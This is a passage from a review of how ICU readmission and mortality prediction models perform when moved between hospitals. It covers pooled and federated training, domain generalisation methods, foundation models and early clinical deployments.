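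The rest of the gap comes from comparisons between the groups. At Amsterdam UMC, about half of the patient pairs that the AUROC compares contain one cardiac surgery patient and one other patient. The published figures imply that the local model ranked about 83% of these mixed pairs correctly and the pooled model about 74%. This difference accounts for more than four-fifths of the 0.054 gap.

The predicted risks show what went wrong:

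| Patients | Actual rate | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Pooled model | Amsterdam UMC model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC, cardiac surgery | 2.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Amsterdam UMC, others | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| OLVG, cardiac surgery | 4.3% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| OLVG, others | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 8.4% |

At Amsterdam UMC, the outside models overestimated cardiac surgery patients' risk roughly three- to fourfold. The pooled model was almost exactly right for everyone else. Across all patients, it predicted a rate of 8.1%, but the actual rate was 5.9%. A hospital that saw only these totals might lower every patient's odds by the same factor. This would reduce the average prediction for other patients to about 7%, well below their actual rate of 9.2%, and leave the average for cardiac surgery patients at about 5%, more than double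 their actual rate.

Dam and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between hospitals. OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive techniques, so its cardiac surgery patients may not be comparable. Cardiac surgery patients also follow a strict local protocol for ICU admission and discharge, so how soon they leave and in what condition depends on the hospital. If Amsterdam UMC's protocol sends patients to the ward only when they are very unlikely to return, a model trained elsewhere can't account for this using their vital signs.

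The Amsterdam UMC model seems to have relied on a local testing habit, even though the researchers had removed measurement counts. Its most important input was whether staff had measured creatine kinase-MB, an enzyme that the heart releases when damaged. At that hospital, the test probably identified patients who had just had heart surgery and would soon recover. Once the researchers removed cardiac surgery patients, the most important inputs became albumin, heart rate and oxygen therapy, much like those of the outside models.

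### A detector of unfamiliar patients

Dam and colleagues also tried to identify patients for whom a model might be unreliable. For each hospital they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs them. It learns to reconstruct data well for the kinds of patient in its training data, so a large error suggests a patient unlike those.

Cardiac surgery again explained most of the differences. For OLVG patients, scores from the Maasstad and OLVG detectors had a correlation of 0.48. Excluding cardiac surgery patients raised it to 0.87, meaning the two detectors largely gave similar scores for how unusual the remaining patients were.

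The researchers then checked whether the readmission models did worse on patients to whom the detector trained on the pooled data gave higher unfamiliarity scores. All the models did worse on the 1% of patients with the highest scores. Below that level, the Amsterdam UMC model became less accurate as scores rose, while the outside models' accuracy was lower but steady. Without cardiac surgery patients, all the models performed similarly.

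A hospital could use such scores to warn doctors about very unusual patients. But the detector uses only the inputs, so it can't identify patients whose inputs resemble the training data but whose risk differs. The pooled model's training data included about 11,500 cardiac surgery patients from OLVG, yet the model still predicted three times the actual risk for such patients at Amsterdam UMC. A hospital can detect this kind of difference, called a conditional shift, only from the outcomes of its own patients.

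### From Seoul to the United States

The Korean model iREAD had a harder test, on two US databases. *Multicenter validation of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit readmission* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained it at Seoul National University Hospital, where they had data on 70,842 ICU admissions. The model combines a neural network for sequences with gradient boosting and uses 30 routine inputs. The table compares its AUROC with that of APACHE II, an older severity score not fitted to the Seoul data.

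| Test data | iREAD, within 48 hours | APACHE II, within 48 hours | iREAD, any time | APACHE II, any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 0.771 | 0.589 | 0.820 | 0.632 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.726 | 0.700 | 0.768 | 0.685 |
| eICU | 0.686 | 0.676 | 0.725 | 0.684 |

iREAD's AUROC for readmission at any time fell by 0.052 in MIMIC-III and 0.095 in eICU. For readmission within 48 hours, which it was designed to predict, its AUROC fell by 0.045 and 0.085. These falls are unremarkable, but iREAD's lead over APACHE II for early readmission shrank from 0.182 in Seoul to 0.026 in MIMIC-III and 0.010 in eICU. The paper reports that iREAD was significantly better than every alternative in all three datasets. In eICU, however, the 95% intervals for the early-readmission AUROCs of iREAD and APACHE II overlap almost completely, and a lead of 0.010 would hardly justify installing a new system.

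Among the simpler models trained in Seoul, a random forest's performance dropped much more abroad than a logistic regression's. The random forest's AUROC for readmission at any time fell from 0.792 to 0.627 in MIMIC-III, while the logistic regression's fell from 0.722 to 0.709.

Differences in how the outcome was defined and identified could explain some of these losses. iREAD's outcome includes returns to the ICU, as well as deaths and new do-not-resuscitate orders on the ward. Clinicians checked the events in Seoul, but the researchers had to rely on automatic rules in the US data. In MIMIC-III, they couldn't tell a return to the ICU from a trip to the operating room, so they merged stays less than 24 hours apart. In the ten health systems, more than half of the unplanned returns within 48 hours came within the first 24, so this rule probably removed many real early readmissions. In eICU,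 they treated step-down units as ordinary wards, and the early event rate was 4.8%, compared with 2.2% in both Seoul and MIMIC-III.

Lim and colleagues describe iREAD as almost perfectly calibrated, with an average calibration error between 0.029 and 0.047. But they adjusted their calibration curves to offset the rarity of readmission, so these figures don't show whether about 5% of patients given a 5% risk are readmitted. On the ordinary probability scale, an error of three to five percentage points would be large, because only 2% to 5% of patients are readmitted.

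### From Boston to Korea, and a retrained German model

The 2026 study tested transfer in the opposite direction. Its neural network, trained on 50,261 stays in MIMIC-IV, predicted readmission or death within seven days, which followed about 7% of stays in both datasets. The network had an AUROC of 0.802 in Boston and 0.756 for 4,852 stays at Kangwon National University Hospital in Korea. SWIFT, a five-item readmission score, had an AUROC of 0.69 in Boston and 0.68 in Korea. Unlike iREAD, the network therefore kept most of its advantage, although SWIFT is a weak baseline.

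Hegselmann and colleagues built a model to predict readmission or death within three days at the university hospital in Münster, Germany. They retrained it on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from Boston, before testing it there, so they transferred only the choice of inputs and the method. The AUROC was 0.680 in Münster and 0.760 in MIMIC-IV, which suggests that readmissions are easier to predict in Boston. The researchers mainly credit the better quality of the Boston data, though differences in patients or discharge practices could also contribute.

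Their work does show how a model can depend on local procedures. Two senior physicians and a developer spent four hours examining the 85 curves that made up the model and removed 18. Five of those described a blood-clotting test whose measurement procedure had changed in 2019, so what the model had learned from the test no longer applied even in Münster. Removing all 18 raised the AUROC in Münster from 0.646 to 0.680.

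### A smaller fall from a lower level

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so a readmission model at 0.70 has an advantage of 0.20 over guessing, while a mortality model at 0.90 has an advantage of 0.40. The same fall in AUROC therefore removes a larger share of the readmission model's advantage. The table gives this share for each fall and includes the Seoul mortality model described earlier for comparison.

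| Outcome and transfer | At source | At target | Fall | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission or death, Amsterdam UMC to Leiden | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Readmission or death, OLVG to Amsterdam UMC | 0.740 | 0.705 | 0.035 | 15% |
| Readmission or death, Boston to Kangwon | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.046 | 15% |
| Readmission at any time, Seoul to MIMIC-III | 0.820 | 0.768 | 0.052 | 16% |
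| Readmission at any time, Seoul to eICU | 0.820 | 0.725 | 0.095 | 30% |
| Death within 24 hours, Seoul to MIMIC-III | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.074 | 16% |
| Death within 24 hours, Seoul to eICU | 0.964 | 0.886 | 0.078 | 17% |

The two Seoul models are the fairest to compare because they share a source hospital and test databases. In MIMIC-III, the readmission model's AUROC fell less than the mortality model's, but both lost the same share of their advantage. In eICU, the readmission model lost almost twice the share that the mortality model did. The Boston readmission model that lost more than 60% of its advantage in Dresden also lost a far larger share than the Boston mortality models did there.

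Readmission models therefore don't transfer better than mortality models. Their AUROCs sometimes fall by less, but mainly because they start lower. There is less evidence than for mortality models, and studies define readmission differently, which makes it hard to tell how much of a drop in performance comes from the model and how much from the definition. Judging by the tests in the table, a hospital that imports a readmission model should expect an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.77. It should also check the predicted risks separately for groups such as cardiac surgery patients, whose discharge follows a local protocol.

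## Does training on many hospitals solve the problem?

An early test of pooled training gave encouraging results. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann reported it in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018), using 50,106 eICU stays from 46 hospitals with at least 500 eligible stays each. They trained one logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death in hospital from 82 first-day inputs, none of them treatments, and tested it at each of the other hospitals.

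The model had an AUROC of 0.854 and an SMR of 0.998 in cross-validation on the training data, where each patient's risk comes from a version of the model trained without that patient. Average performance at the new hospitals was only a little worse, but AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 and SMRs from 0.56 to 1.43. The model predicted nearly 80% more deaths than occurred at the hospital with the lowest SMR, and only 70% of the deaths at the hospital with the highest.

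Some of this spread is due to chance. For a hospital with 500 stays and 45 deaths, the margin of error is about ±0.07 for an AUROC of 0.85 and about ±0.3 for an SMR of 1. Chance could explain the highest AUROC, but probably not the lowest, so good average performance at new hospitals didn't guarantee good performance at each one.

The researchers also tried rescaling each new hospital's inputs by that hospital's own averages and spreads, but this made no noticeable difference. Rescaling should correct for a laboratory whose results all run high, but it also hides real differences in how sick the patients are.

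In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues compared the pooled model with a local one at the largest test hospital. They set aside 500 patients for testing, then trained local models on 200 of the remaining patients, then 400, and so on. They used the same training patients to recalibrate the pooled model. Recalibration changes the predicted risks but not how the model ranks patients, so the pooled model's AUROC stayed at 0.849. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 with 200 training patients to 0.796 with 2,400. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

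At eICU's overall death rate of 9%, the local model's first 200 patients would include about 18 deaths, far too few to estimate 82 weights. Even 2,400 patients would include fewer than three deaths per weight. Johnson and colleagues expected the local model to keep improving with more data, but still concluded that hospitals make their models worse by developing them alone.

### Four databases from three countries

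The hospitals in that study all belonged to one US telehealth programme. Rockenschaub and colleagues set a harder test with Amsterdam, HiRID (from Bern), eICU and MIMIC-IV (from Boston), which differ in country, software and patients. They trained neural networks on each database alone, on the three databases other than the test database, and on all four. The final version of the study, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, reports the same main results as the 2023 preprint, which gives these AUROCs for death in the ICU:

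| Training data | Tested in Amsterdam | Tested in Bern | Tested on eICU | Tested in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| Bern | 0.753 | 0.859 | 0.730 | 0.756 |
| eICU | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.848 |
| Boston | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.869 |
| The three other databases | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| All four databases | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.869 |

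A model trained on the three other databases did about as well as the best model trained on one of them. Its AUROC was slightly higher in Amsterdam and eICU, slightly lower in Boston, and 0.023 lower in Bern. Pooling was more useful for avoiding a bad source. At the eICU hospitals, the Bern model had an AUROC of 0.730 and the pooled model had 0.828, and a similar hospital wouldn't know which single source suited it best before testing the models on its own patients.

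The pooled models still had lower AUROCs than the local ones, by 0.012 in Amsterdam, about 0.03 in eICU and Boston, and 0.074 in Bern. Adding the other databases to the local data changed the AUROC by no more than 0.006 in either direction. Outside data therefore made little difference for a hospital with thousands of its own patients.

The results differed for other outcomes. For sepsis, the pooled model beat every model trained on one outside source at all four test sites, by about 0.02 on average. For acute kidney injury, it was worse than the best of those models at all four sites, by about 0.03.

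Pooling did not fix calibration either. Rockenschaub and colleagues adjusted each model's predicted risks to match the outcomes of held-out patients from its training databases, but the pooled models still often overestimated risk at the new site. One likely reason is that death rates differ between databases. For example, 5.5% of patients in eICU died in the ICU, compared with 8.7% in the other three databases. A larger pool gives a better estimate of the average hospital's death rate, but the rate at a new hospital may be far from that average.

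### Algorithms designed to generalise

Ordinary pooled training minimises the average error across all the training data. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five algorithms meant to find relationships that hold at more than one hospital.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) concentrates on the source where the model currently does worst. All sources start with equal weight. After each training step, the algorithm updates the weights:

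new weight = old weight × e^(η × loss), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

Here the loss is the model's error at that source, and η is a small number such as 0.01. Suppose three sources have losses of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45. If these losses stayed the same for 1,000 steps, the weights would move from a third each to 7%, 11% and 82%. In practice, the third loss would fall as the model improved there, which would slow the shift. The hope is that a model that does not perform very badly at any training hospital will also avoid performing very badly at a new one.

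Log loss tends to be higher where deaths are more common, so a high loss doesn't always mean a poor model. Giving every patient the average risk produces a log loss of 0.44 in Amsterdam and 0.21 in eICU. GroupDRO may therefore put extra weight on Amsterdam simply because more patients die there.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares what happens inside the neural network. The early layers turn a patient's record into a list of numbers, and the later layers turn those numbers into a risk. CORAL adds a penalty when the numbers have different averages, or vary together in different ways, at different training hospitals:

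total loss = prediction error + γ × difference between hospitals

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. If one hospital tests every patient for lactate, a network that relies on this habit will produce different internal numbers for that hospital, and the penalty discourages this. But the penalty also applies when the numbers differ because the patients' illnesses differ. Making the internal numbers similar for Amsterdam and eICU may therefore remove some of the information that explains why their death rates differ.

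Of the other three algorithms, VREx penalises differences in error between hospitals, and Fishr penalises differences in the changes that each hospital's data would make to the model. MLDG holds out some of the training hospitals at each step and favours changes that also improve predictions at those hospitals. The table gives AUROCs for predicting death, with each model trained on three databases and tested on the fourth. The figures for ordinary training differ slightly from those in the previous table.

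| Training method | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| VREx | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Fishr | 0.803 | 0.679 | 0.803 | 0.690 |
| MLDG | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.837 |
| GroupDRO | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.848 |

GroupDRO had the best record. In 12 tests (three outcomes in each of four databases), it was significantly better than ordinary training twice and never significantly worse. But its largest gain for death, from 0.833 to 0.848 in Boston, only matched the result of ordinary training on eICU alone. The threshold for significance was also lenient (p < 0.1), so with five algorithms and 12 tests each, about six significant differences would be expected by chance.

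Some of the algorithms made predictions much worse. Fishr lowered the AUROC for death by more than 0.11 in Bern and Boston. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, the largest improvement in the study, but lowered it at the other three sites, by as much as 0.148. A hospital without its own test data couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that three training databases may be too few for the algorithms to identify stable relationships. A pattern can easily hold in three databases by coincidence. More databases might help, but they would also improve ordinary training and leave less room for a special algorithm to improve on it. The algorithms also have no information about the new hospital, so they can't prepare a model for a difference that is absent from the training data. The researchers also cite a large image classification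 benchmark that found no consistent improvement from such methods.

Earlier researchers struggled to find losses in performance within eICU that these algorithms could fix. *An empirical framework for domain generalization in clinical settings* (2021) treated US regions as separate sources, but ordinary models already worked well from one region to another. In a 2022 follow-up, Spathis and Hyland also struggled to find groups of eICU patients to which models transferred badly. Singh and colleagues' regional models likewise lost almost no AUROC. Rockenschaub and colleagues think that with 208 hospitals, nearly every test hospital resembles at least one in the training data. But regional averages can hide poor results at individual hospitals, and the hospital with an AUROC of 0.688 in the 2018 study was also in eICU.

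### More hospitals or more patients

Statistical theory helps to explain what a larger pool can and can't improve. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, split a model's average squared error at a new hospital into three parts:

error at a new hospital = error in the weights + variation between hospitals + variation between patients

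The formula applies to continuous outcomes, such as length of stay, and assumes that the model has the right form. More training data reduces only the first part. The second part comes from how the new hospital differs from the average one, and only information about that hospital can reduce it.

In one set of simulations, the variance between hospitals was 4 and the variance between patients was 1, so even a model with perfect weights would have an error of 5. A model trained on 200 patients from ten hospitals had an error of 5.47. Training on 1,000 patients from the same ten hospitals lowered the error only to 5.45, while spreading the 1,000 patients over 50 hospitals lowered it to 5.05. Adding hospitals helped more than adding patients because patients from the same hospital share its peculiarities. But adding hospitals could not lower the error below 5, and four-fifths of that minimum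 came from differences between hospitals that the model could not predict.

These simulations used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each training hospital its own adjustment. An ordinary regression treats 300 patients from one hospital as independent, even though the same hospital practices affect them all. A mixed-effects model accounts for this and estimates the weights common to all hospitals more precisely. The adjustment for a new hospital is unknown, so the model sets it to zero and uses only the common weights.

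Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ICU length of stay in eICU. They trained an ordinary regression and a mixed-effects model on 813 stays from ten hospitals and tested both on 626 stays from 20 others. The squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.560 with ordinary regression and 0.532 with the mixed-effects model, a reduction of 5%. With either model, a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 2.1, so the prediction for a patient who stayed 48 hours could easily have been 23 or 101 hours.

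The researchers call this a stress test. They chose the 20 hospitals whose average length of stay was furthest from the overall average, since the method should help most when hospitals differ a lot. Half of these hospitals had fewer than 19 stays, so some probably looked unusual only by chance. The benefit at a typical hospital could be smaller.

For outcomes such as death, mixed-effects logistic regression probably improves calibration. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ordinary and mixed-effects logistic regressions ranked patients about equally well at new hospitals. In a later simulation study, the mixed-effects models were better calibrated at new hospitals. Many developers don't use the method even when they have data from several hospitals. In a review of 50 multicentre studies of heart disease models, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, 39 ignored the grouping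 of patients by centre.

### Training together without sharing records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from combining their records. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without doing so. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the resulting weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the average to every hospital for another round.

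In August 2026, Burkhart and colleagues tested this on their CLIF records from Chicago, Northwestern and Boston. They used generative event models, which treat a hospital stay as a sequence of events, such as a transfer or a laboratory result in a certain range. The models learn to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers then cut off each record at 24 hours, took the model's internal summary of the patient, and fitted a logistic regression to that summary for each of 12 outcomes, including death. The table gives average AUROCs across all 12.

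| Model | At its own health system | At the other two | Loss | Gain from training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.002 |
| Event model, one pass through the data | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Event model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The event models lost much less performance than the others when the researchers moved them to another hospital. Predicting every kind of event may force a model to learn more about a patient's general condition, while a model trained on a single outcome can rely on a few local clues. But the comparison may not be fair. The researchers fitted the final regressions on "each respective training set", which may mean the target hospital's patients. If so, the transferred event models benefited from local outcomes and the gradient boosting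 models did not.

The gain from pooling was small for every kind of model. For gradient boosting, training on all three systems raised the AUROC at Northwestern but slightly lowered it in Chicago and Boston. Each system had more than 15,000 stays of its own for training, so the local models were already strong.

Federated training with simple averaging came fairly close to central training. After ten rounds, its AUROC was 0.011 to 0.024 lower than with all the records in one place. A version with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next round, did slightly better. FedAdam, a more elaborate method, did far worse, with an AUROC 0.132 to 0.168 lower than central training. Most of the benefit came within five rounds, so hospitals wouldn't need to exchange weights many times.

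The federated models were no better than local models trained on all of a system's data for the same number of passes. Even with momentum, the difference ranged from a gain of 0.001 to a loss of 0.008. When the researchers restricted the local data, federated models trained at the other two systems generally beat a local model that had few patients, but local models became competitive after about 3,000 patients. That number varied by health system and measure, and Burkhart and colleagues don't give a separate threshold for predicting death.

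### Foundation models for intensive care

The event models are a kind of foundation model, a large model that researchers first train on a general task and then adapt to particular predictions. Several teams are building foundation models from ICU data, and the largest, ICareFM, uses data from far more patients than the studies above. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026) trained it to predict the time until various events, using more than a billion measurements from 650,000 stays in the United States, several European countries and China.

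The developers report that ICareFM consistently outperforms conventional models and recent foundation models, including at hospitals that supplied no training data. It can also predict outcomes it wasn't trained on. The variety of countries in its training data addresses a weakness of earlier pools, which came almost entirely from the United States and western Europe. The developers are preparing the combined dataset for release, according to their project page. They outlined the approach in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024).

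*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) tested a smaller model on a dataset not used in its initial training. Once adapted to predict death in that dataset, the model outperformed models trained from scratch, mainly when fewer than 5,000 patients were available for the adaptation. Burkhart and colleagues found a figure of the same order, 3,000, with different models and hospitals.

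Another approach is to keep more of the original record. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, built a model that reads each measurement with its unit and time, without first averaging the data by hour. A model that receives the unit could in principle learn that a glucose of 7.6 millimoles per litre is normal. It would need examples in both units, and the unit wouldn't show other differences, such as whether a laboratory includes potassium in the anion gap.

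A large training dataset doesn't have to include many hospitals. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* took a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it in Boston and at a children's hospital in Toronto. According to Burkhart and colleagues, continuing the model's general training on local records quickly made it perform as well as the best local models. This supports adapting a model to a hospital's own data more than using it unchanged.

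### A pooled model with a local correction

Hospitals don't have to choose between a pooled model and a local one. They can start from the pooled model and learn only how their own patients differ. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, applied this idea to diagnoses. They first trained a gradient boosting model on eICU patients with all diagnoses. Then, for each of 17 diagnosis groups, they added a correction:

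log-odds of death = pooled model's log-odds + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …

The fitting procedure penalises large values of d, so a correction stays at or near zero unless the group's own outcomes give good evidence for it. A small group's model therefore stays close to the pooled model, while a large group's model can differ more.

The smallest group the paper reports in detail had 954 patients and 75 deaths. A model trained on that group alone had an AUROC of 0.83, while the pooled and corrected models both had 0.86. In the sepsis group, which had 8,512 patients, the AUROCs were 0.85 for the group's own model, 0.84 for the pooled model and 0.85 for the corrected one. The correction hardly improved ranking over pooling, but in both groups the corrected model matched the better of the other two.

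Xu and colleagues also report better calibration than with the pooled model, but they recalibrated the corrected models within each diagnosis group and the pooled model only across all patients. Most of the improvement could come from recalibrating within groups, which would be much simpler to do alone. The method could treat a new hospital as the group to correct for, but the study doesn't show how well that works because it tested the models on patients from the same database without holding out hospitals.

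### Why studies disagree about local and pooled models

Several later studies seem to contradict the conclusion that hospitals get worse models by training them alone. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested a model trained on data from many hospitals to predict whether children in hospital would need intensive care. The model did much worse at a single hospital than in its multi-hospital tests, while models built at that hospital with the same methods and inputs performed very well. Dam and colleagues found that, at Amsterdam UMC, a pooled readmission model ranked patients less well than the local model did. Bohlen and colleagues found that adding Boston data to Dresden's stopped improving death predictions once they had between 500 and 4,250 Dresden patients, depending on the model.

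Published averages can't show whether training on many hospitals solves the problem. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, found higher AUROCs in single-centre studies than in multicentre ones. It suggests that more uniform patients make prediction easier, but a narrower spread of risk should lower the AUROC. It also gives a more likely reason, which is that single-centre studies often test a model at the hospital where it was trained. If so, their higher AUROCs are little help in judging whether a model trained at one hospital or at many would work better at the same new hospital.

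Direct comparisons on the same patients are more informative. The table compares the 2018 experiment with the four-database study, whose local training numbers are calculated from its 64% training share.

| Test site | Local patients used for training | AUROC, outside pooled model | AUROC, local model | Advantage of the local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eICU test hospital | 200 | 0.849 | 0.614 | −0.235 |
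| Largest eICU test hospital | 2,400 | 0.849 | 0.796 | −0.053 |
| Amsterdam | about 6,700 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.012 |
| Bern | about 8,200 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.074 |
| Boston | about 33,300 | 0.839 | 0.869 | 0.030 |
| eICU | about 72,600 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.028 |

Sample size explains much of the disagreement. The pooled model performed better than the local model where the local model was trained on at most 2,400 patients, and worse where it was trained on at least 6,700. This fits the thresholds of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 patients from the newer event and foundation models. But the local advantage was largest in Bern, which had far fewer patients than Boston or eICU, so other factors must matter too.

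The number of local patients needed depends partly on the type of model, and especially on how much it has to learn. The Dresden logistic regression needed only 500 local patients to do without the Boston data, while the one from 2018 was still behind after 2,400. The Dresden model had 28 inputs and the other had 82, so the Dresden model needed fewer local patients to learn its weights. The experiments also tested different uses of outside data. Bohlen and colleagues mixed the Boston patients in with the local ones, while Johnson and colleagues kept the outside model separate and used local patients only to recalibrate it, which corrected its level of risk without relearning its weights.

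The number of training hospitals also differed. The 2018 model was trained on about 23 hospitals, the Dresden comparison used one outside hospital, and Dam and colleagues pooled two. With only one or two outside hospitals, a model can easily treat local practices as general patterns, as Pike's results for observation patterns suggest. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that it is better to train on many hospitals than on many patients from a few.

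But adding more hospitals doesn't help much if they all differ from the target hospital in the same way. In the four-database study, models trained on eICU had an average AUROC of 0.813 in Amsterdam and Bern, compared with 0.812 for models trained on the one Boston hospital. The eICU data came from 208 hospitals and had twice as many eligible stays as the Boston data, but this brought no clear advantage in Europe. Within the United States, models transferred much more easily between hospitals in the same telehealth programme. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude in the journal version that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having "compatible hospitals" in the training data.

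Whether hospitals are compatible depends on the outcome being predicted. Admission to intensive care depends strongly on local resources and protocols, and the developers of the single-hospital models for children say this is probably why their models had an unusually large local advantage. Death depends less directly on these factors, so a pool of hospitals that works for predicting death may not work for predicting admission.

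None of these studies varied the number of training hospitals while keeping their similarity to the target fixed. The 2018 pool was both larger than most of the others and more similar to its test hospitals, so it is unclear whether size or similarity contributed more to its success.

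## What has happened when such models were used on patients?

Nearly all the results so far come from past records, so no doctor saw the predictions and they could not affect anyone's care. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) places AI models on a nine-level scale that starts with identifying a problem. Validation is level 5 and real-time testing is level 6. The higher levels are integration into the staff's workflow, clinical testing and finally routine practice.

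*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals have put few prognostic models for intensive care into practice, and that there is little evidence that these have improved outcomes. The closest evidence comes from models that predict sepsis, readmission to the ICU, or death among all hospital inpatients.

### Five uses and the errors that matter in each

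Hospitals can use these models for five kinds of decision:

| Use | Decision | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing units | Managers judge a unit by its SMR | Risks that are wrong for a kind of patient that some units treat more often |
| Flagging deterioration | Staff check on a patient | Missed patients, or so many false alarms that staff stop responding |
| Timing discharge | Doctors move a patient to a ward | A risk that is too low for a patient who seems ready to leave |
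| Discussing goals of care | Doctors and family consider limiting treatment | A risk that is too high for a patient who could survive |
| Rationing beds | A hospital chooses who gets intensive care | A risk that is low only because similar patients received intensive care |

Staff can often correct the first three kinds of error, though sometimes too late for the patient. A false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time, and a patient who left the ICU too early can return. If an overestimated risk leads doctors to withdraw a ventilator, the patient may die before anyone can discover the error.

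Using a mortality model to ration ICU beds raises a different problem, because the model predicts what happens under the source hospital's usual care, not how much an ICU bed would help. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, recall a pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma because they had gone straight to the ICU, where treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that gave its ICU beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk would deny patients with asthma that treatment. The error could be worse at a new hospital with fewer beds, where these patients might not go straight to the ICU.

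### What hospitals use in 2026

Comparing units is the oldest of these uses, and it still relies mainly on severity scores such as APACHE IV. The most widely used tools for bedside decisions predict outcomes other than death. Hospitals increasingly use automatic alerts for patients who get worse on ordinary wards (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025, *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems*).

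Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to figures from Epic reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Pacmed Critical, the Dutch model that predicts readmission or death after ICU discharge, has also reached routine care. Santeon, a group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals, began introducing it in 2023 and expanding its use in 2024, according to ICT Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026). The article also describes a newer discharge model from Leiden, which sorts patients into five risk groups. Doctors do not yet use it.

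### Duke's model of death in hospital

Brajer and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on 43,180 admissions to Duke University's main hospital in North Carolina. It predicts whether an adult will die in hospital from data recorded before the admission order. The model covers all adult inpatients, not just those in intensive care, and only 2% to 3% of them die.

The researchers tested it on past records from two community hospitals in the same health system. They also ran it on live data at the main hospital for two months in 2019 without showing doctors the predictions, which is called a silent test.

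| Test | Share who died | AUROC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital, 2014–2015 | 3.0% | 0.87 | 12% |
| Main hospital, 2018 | 2.7% | 0.85 | 9.8% |
| First community hospital, 2018 | 1.8% | 0.89 | 8.0% |
| Second community hospital, 2018 | 2.1% | 0.84 | 9.1% |
| Main hospital, silent test, 2019 | 1.6% | 0.86 | 8.5% |

The last column assumes a threshold that catches 60% of the deaths. The model ranked patients best at the first community hospital, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct there than at the main hospital, because fewer patients died. Hospitals that share a model may therefore need different thresholds.

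This is a good example of stable transfer, but the conditions were favourable. The community hospitals are 4 and 30 miles from the main one and belong to a system that uses one brand of record software. The second had only 84 deaths, so its 95% interval is wide (0.80 to 0.89), and a loss of 0.05 remains possible. The article shows calibration only for the 2014–2015 patients, although the death rate at the main hospital later fell by almost half.

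The silent test revealed practical problems that do not show up in past records. Many data elements had changed names since the training period, so the team had to map them again, even at the hospital that had supplied the training data. The software also ran only once a day, at 5 a.m., on data from the previous day, so predictions meant for the moment of admission arrived 5 to 29 hours later.

Brajer and colleagues wrote a one-page fact sheet warning doctors not to use the model to limit care or choose patients for the ICU. They planned first to evaluate using it to find patients who might benefit from a palliative care consultation. The silent test showed that the model could rank patients by risk of death in real time, but it did not show that the ranking would help them.

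### Daily predictions in seven Connecticut hospitals

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that gives predictions to doctors at a hospital network in Connecticut. Each morning, it estimates every inpatient's chances of dying, being discharged, and moving into or out of the ICU. By April 2023 it had more than 200 users in seven hospitals. The developers counted discharge to a hospice as a death, which avoids much of the distortion that hospice transfers cause in other mortality models.

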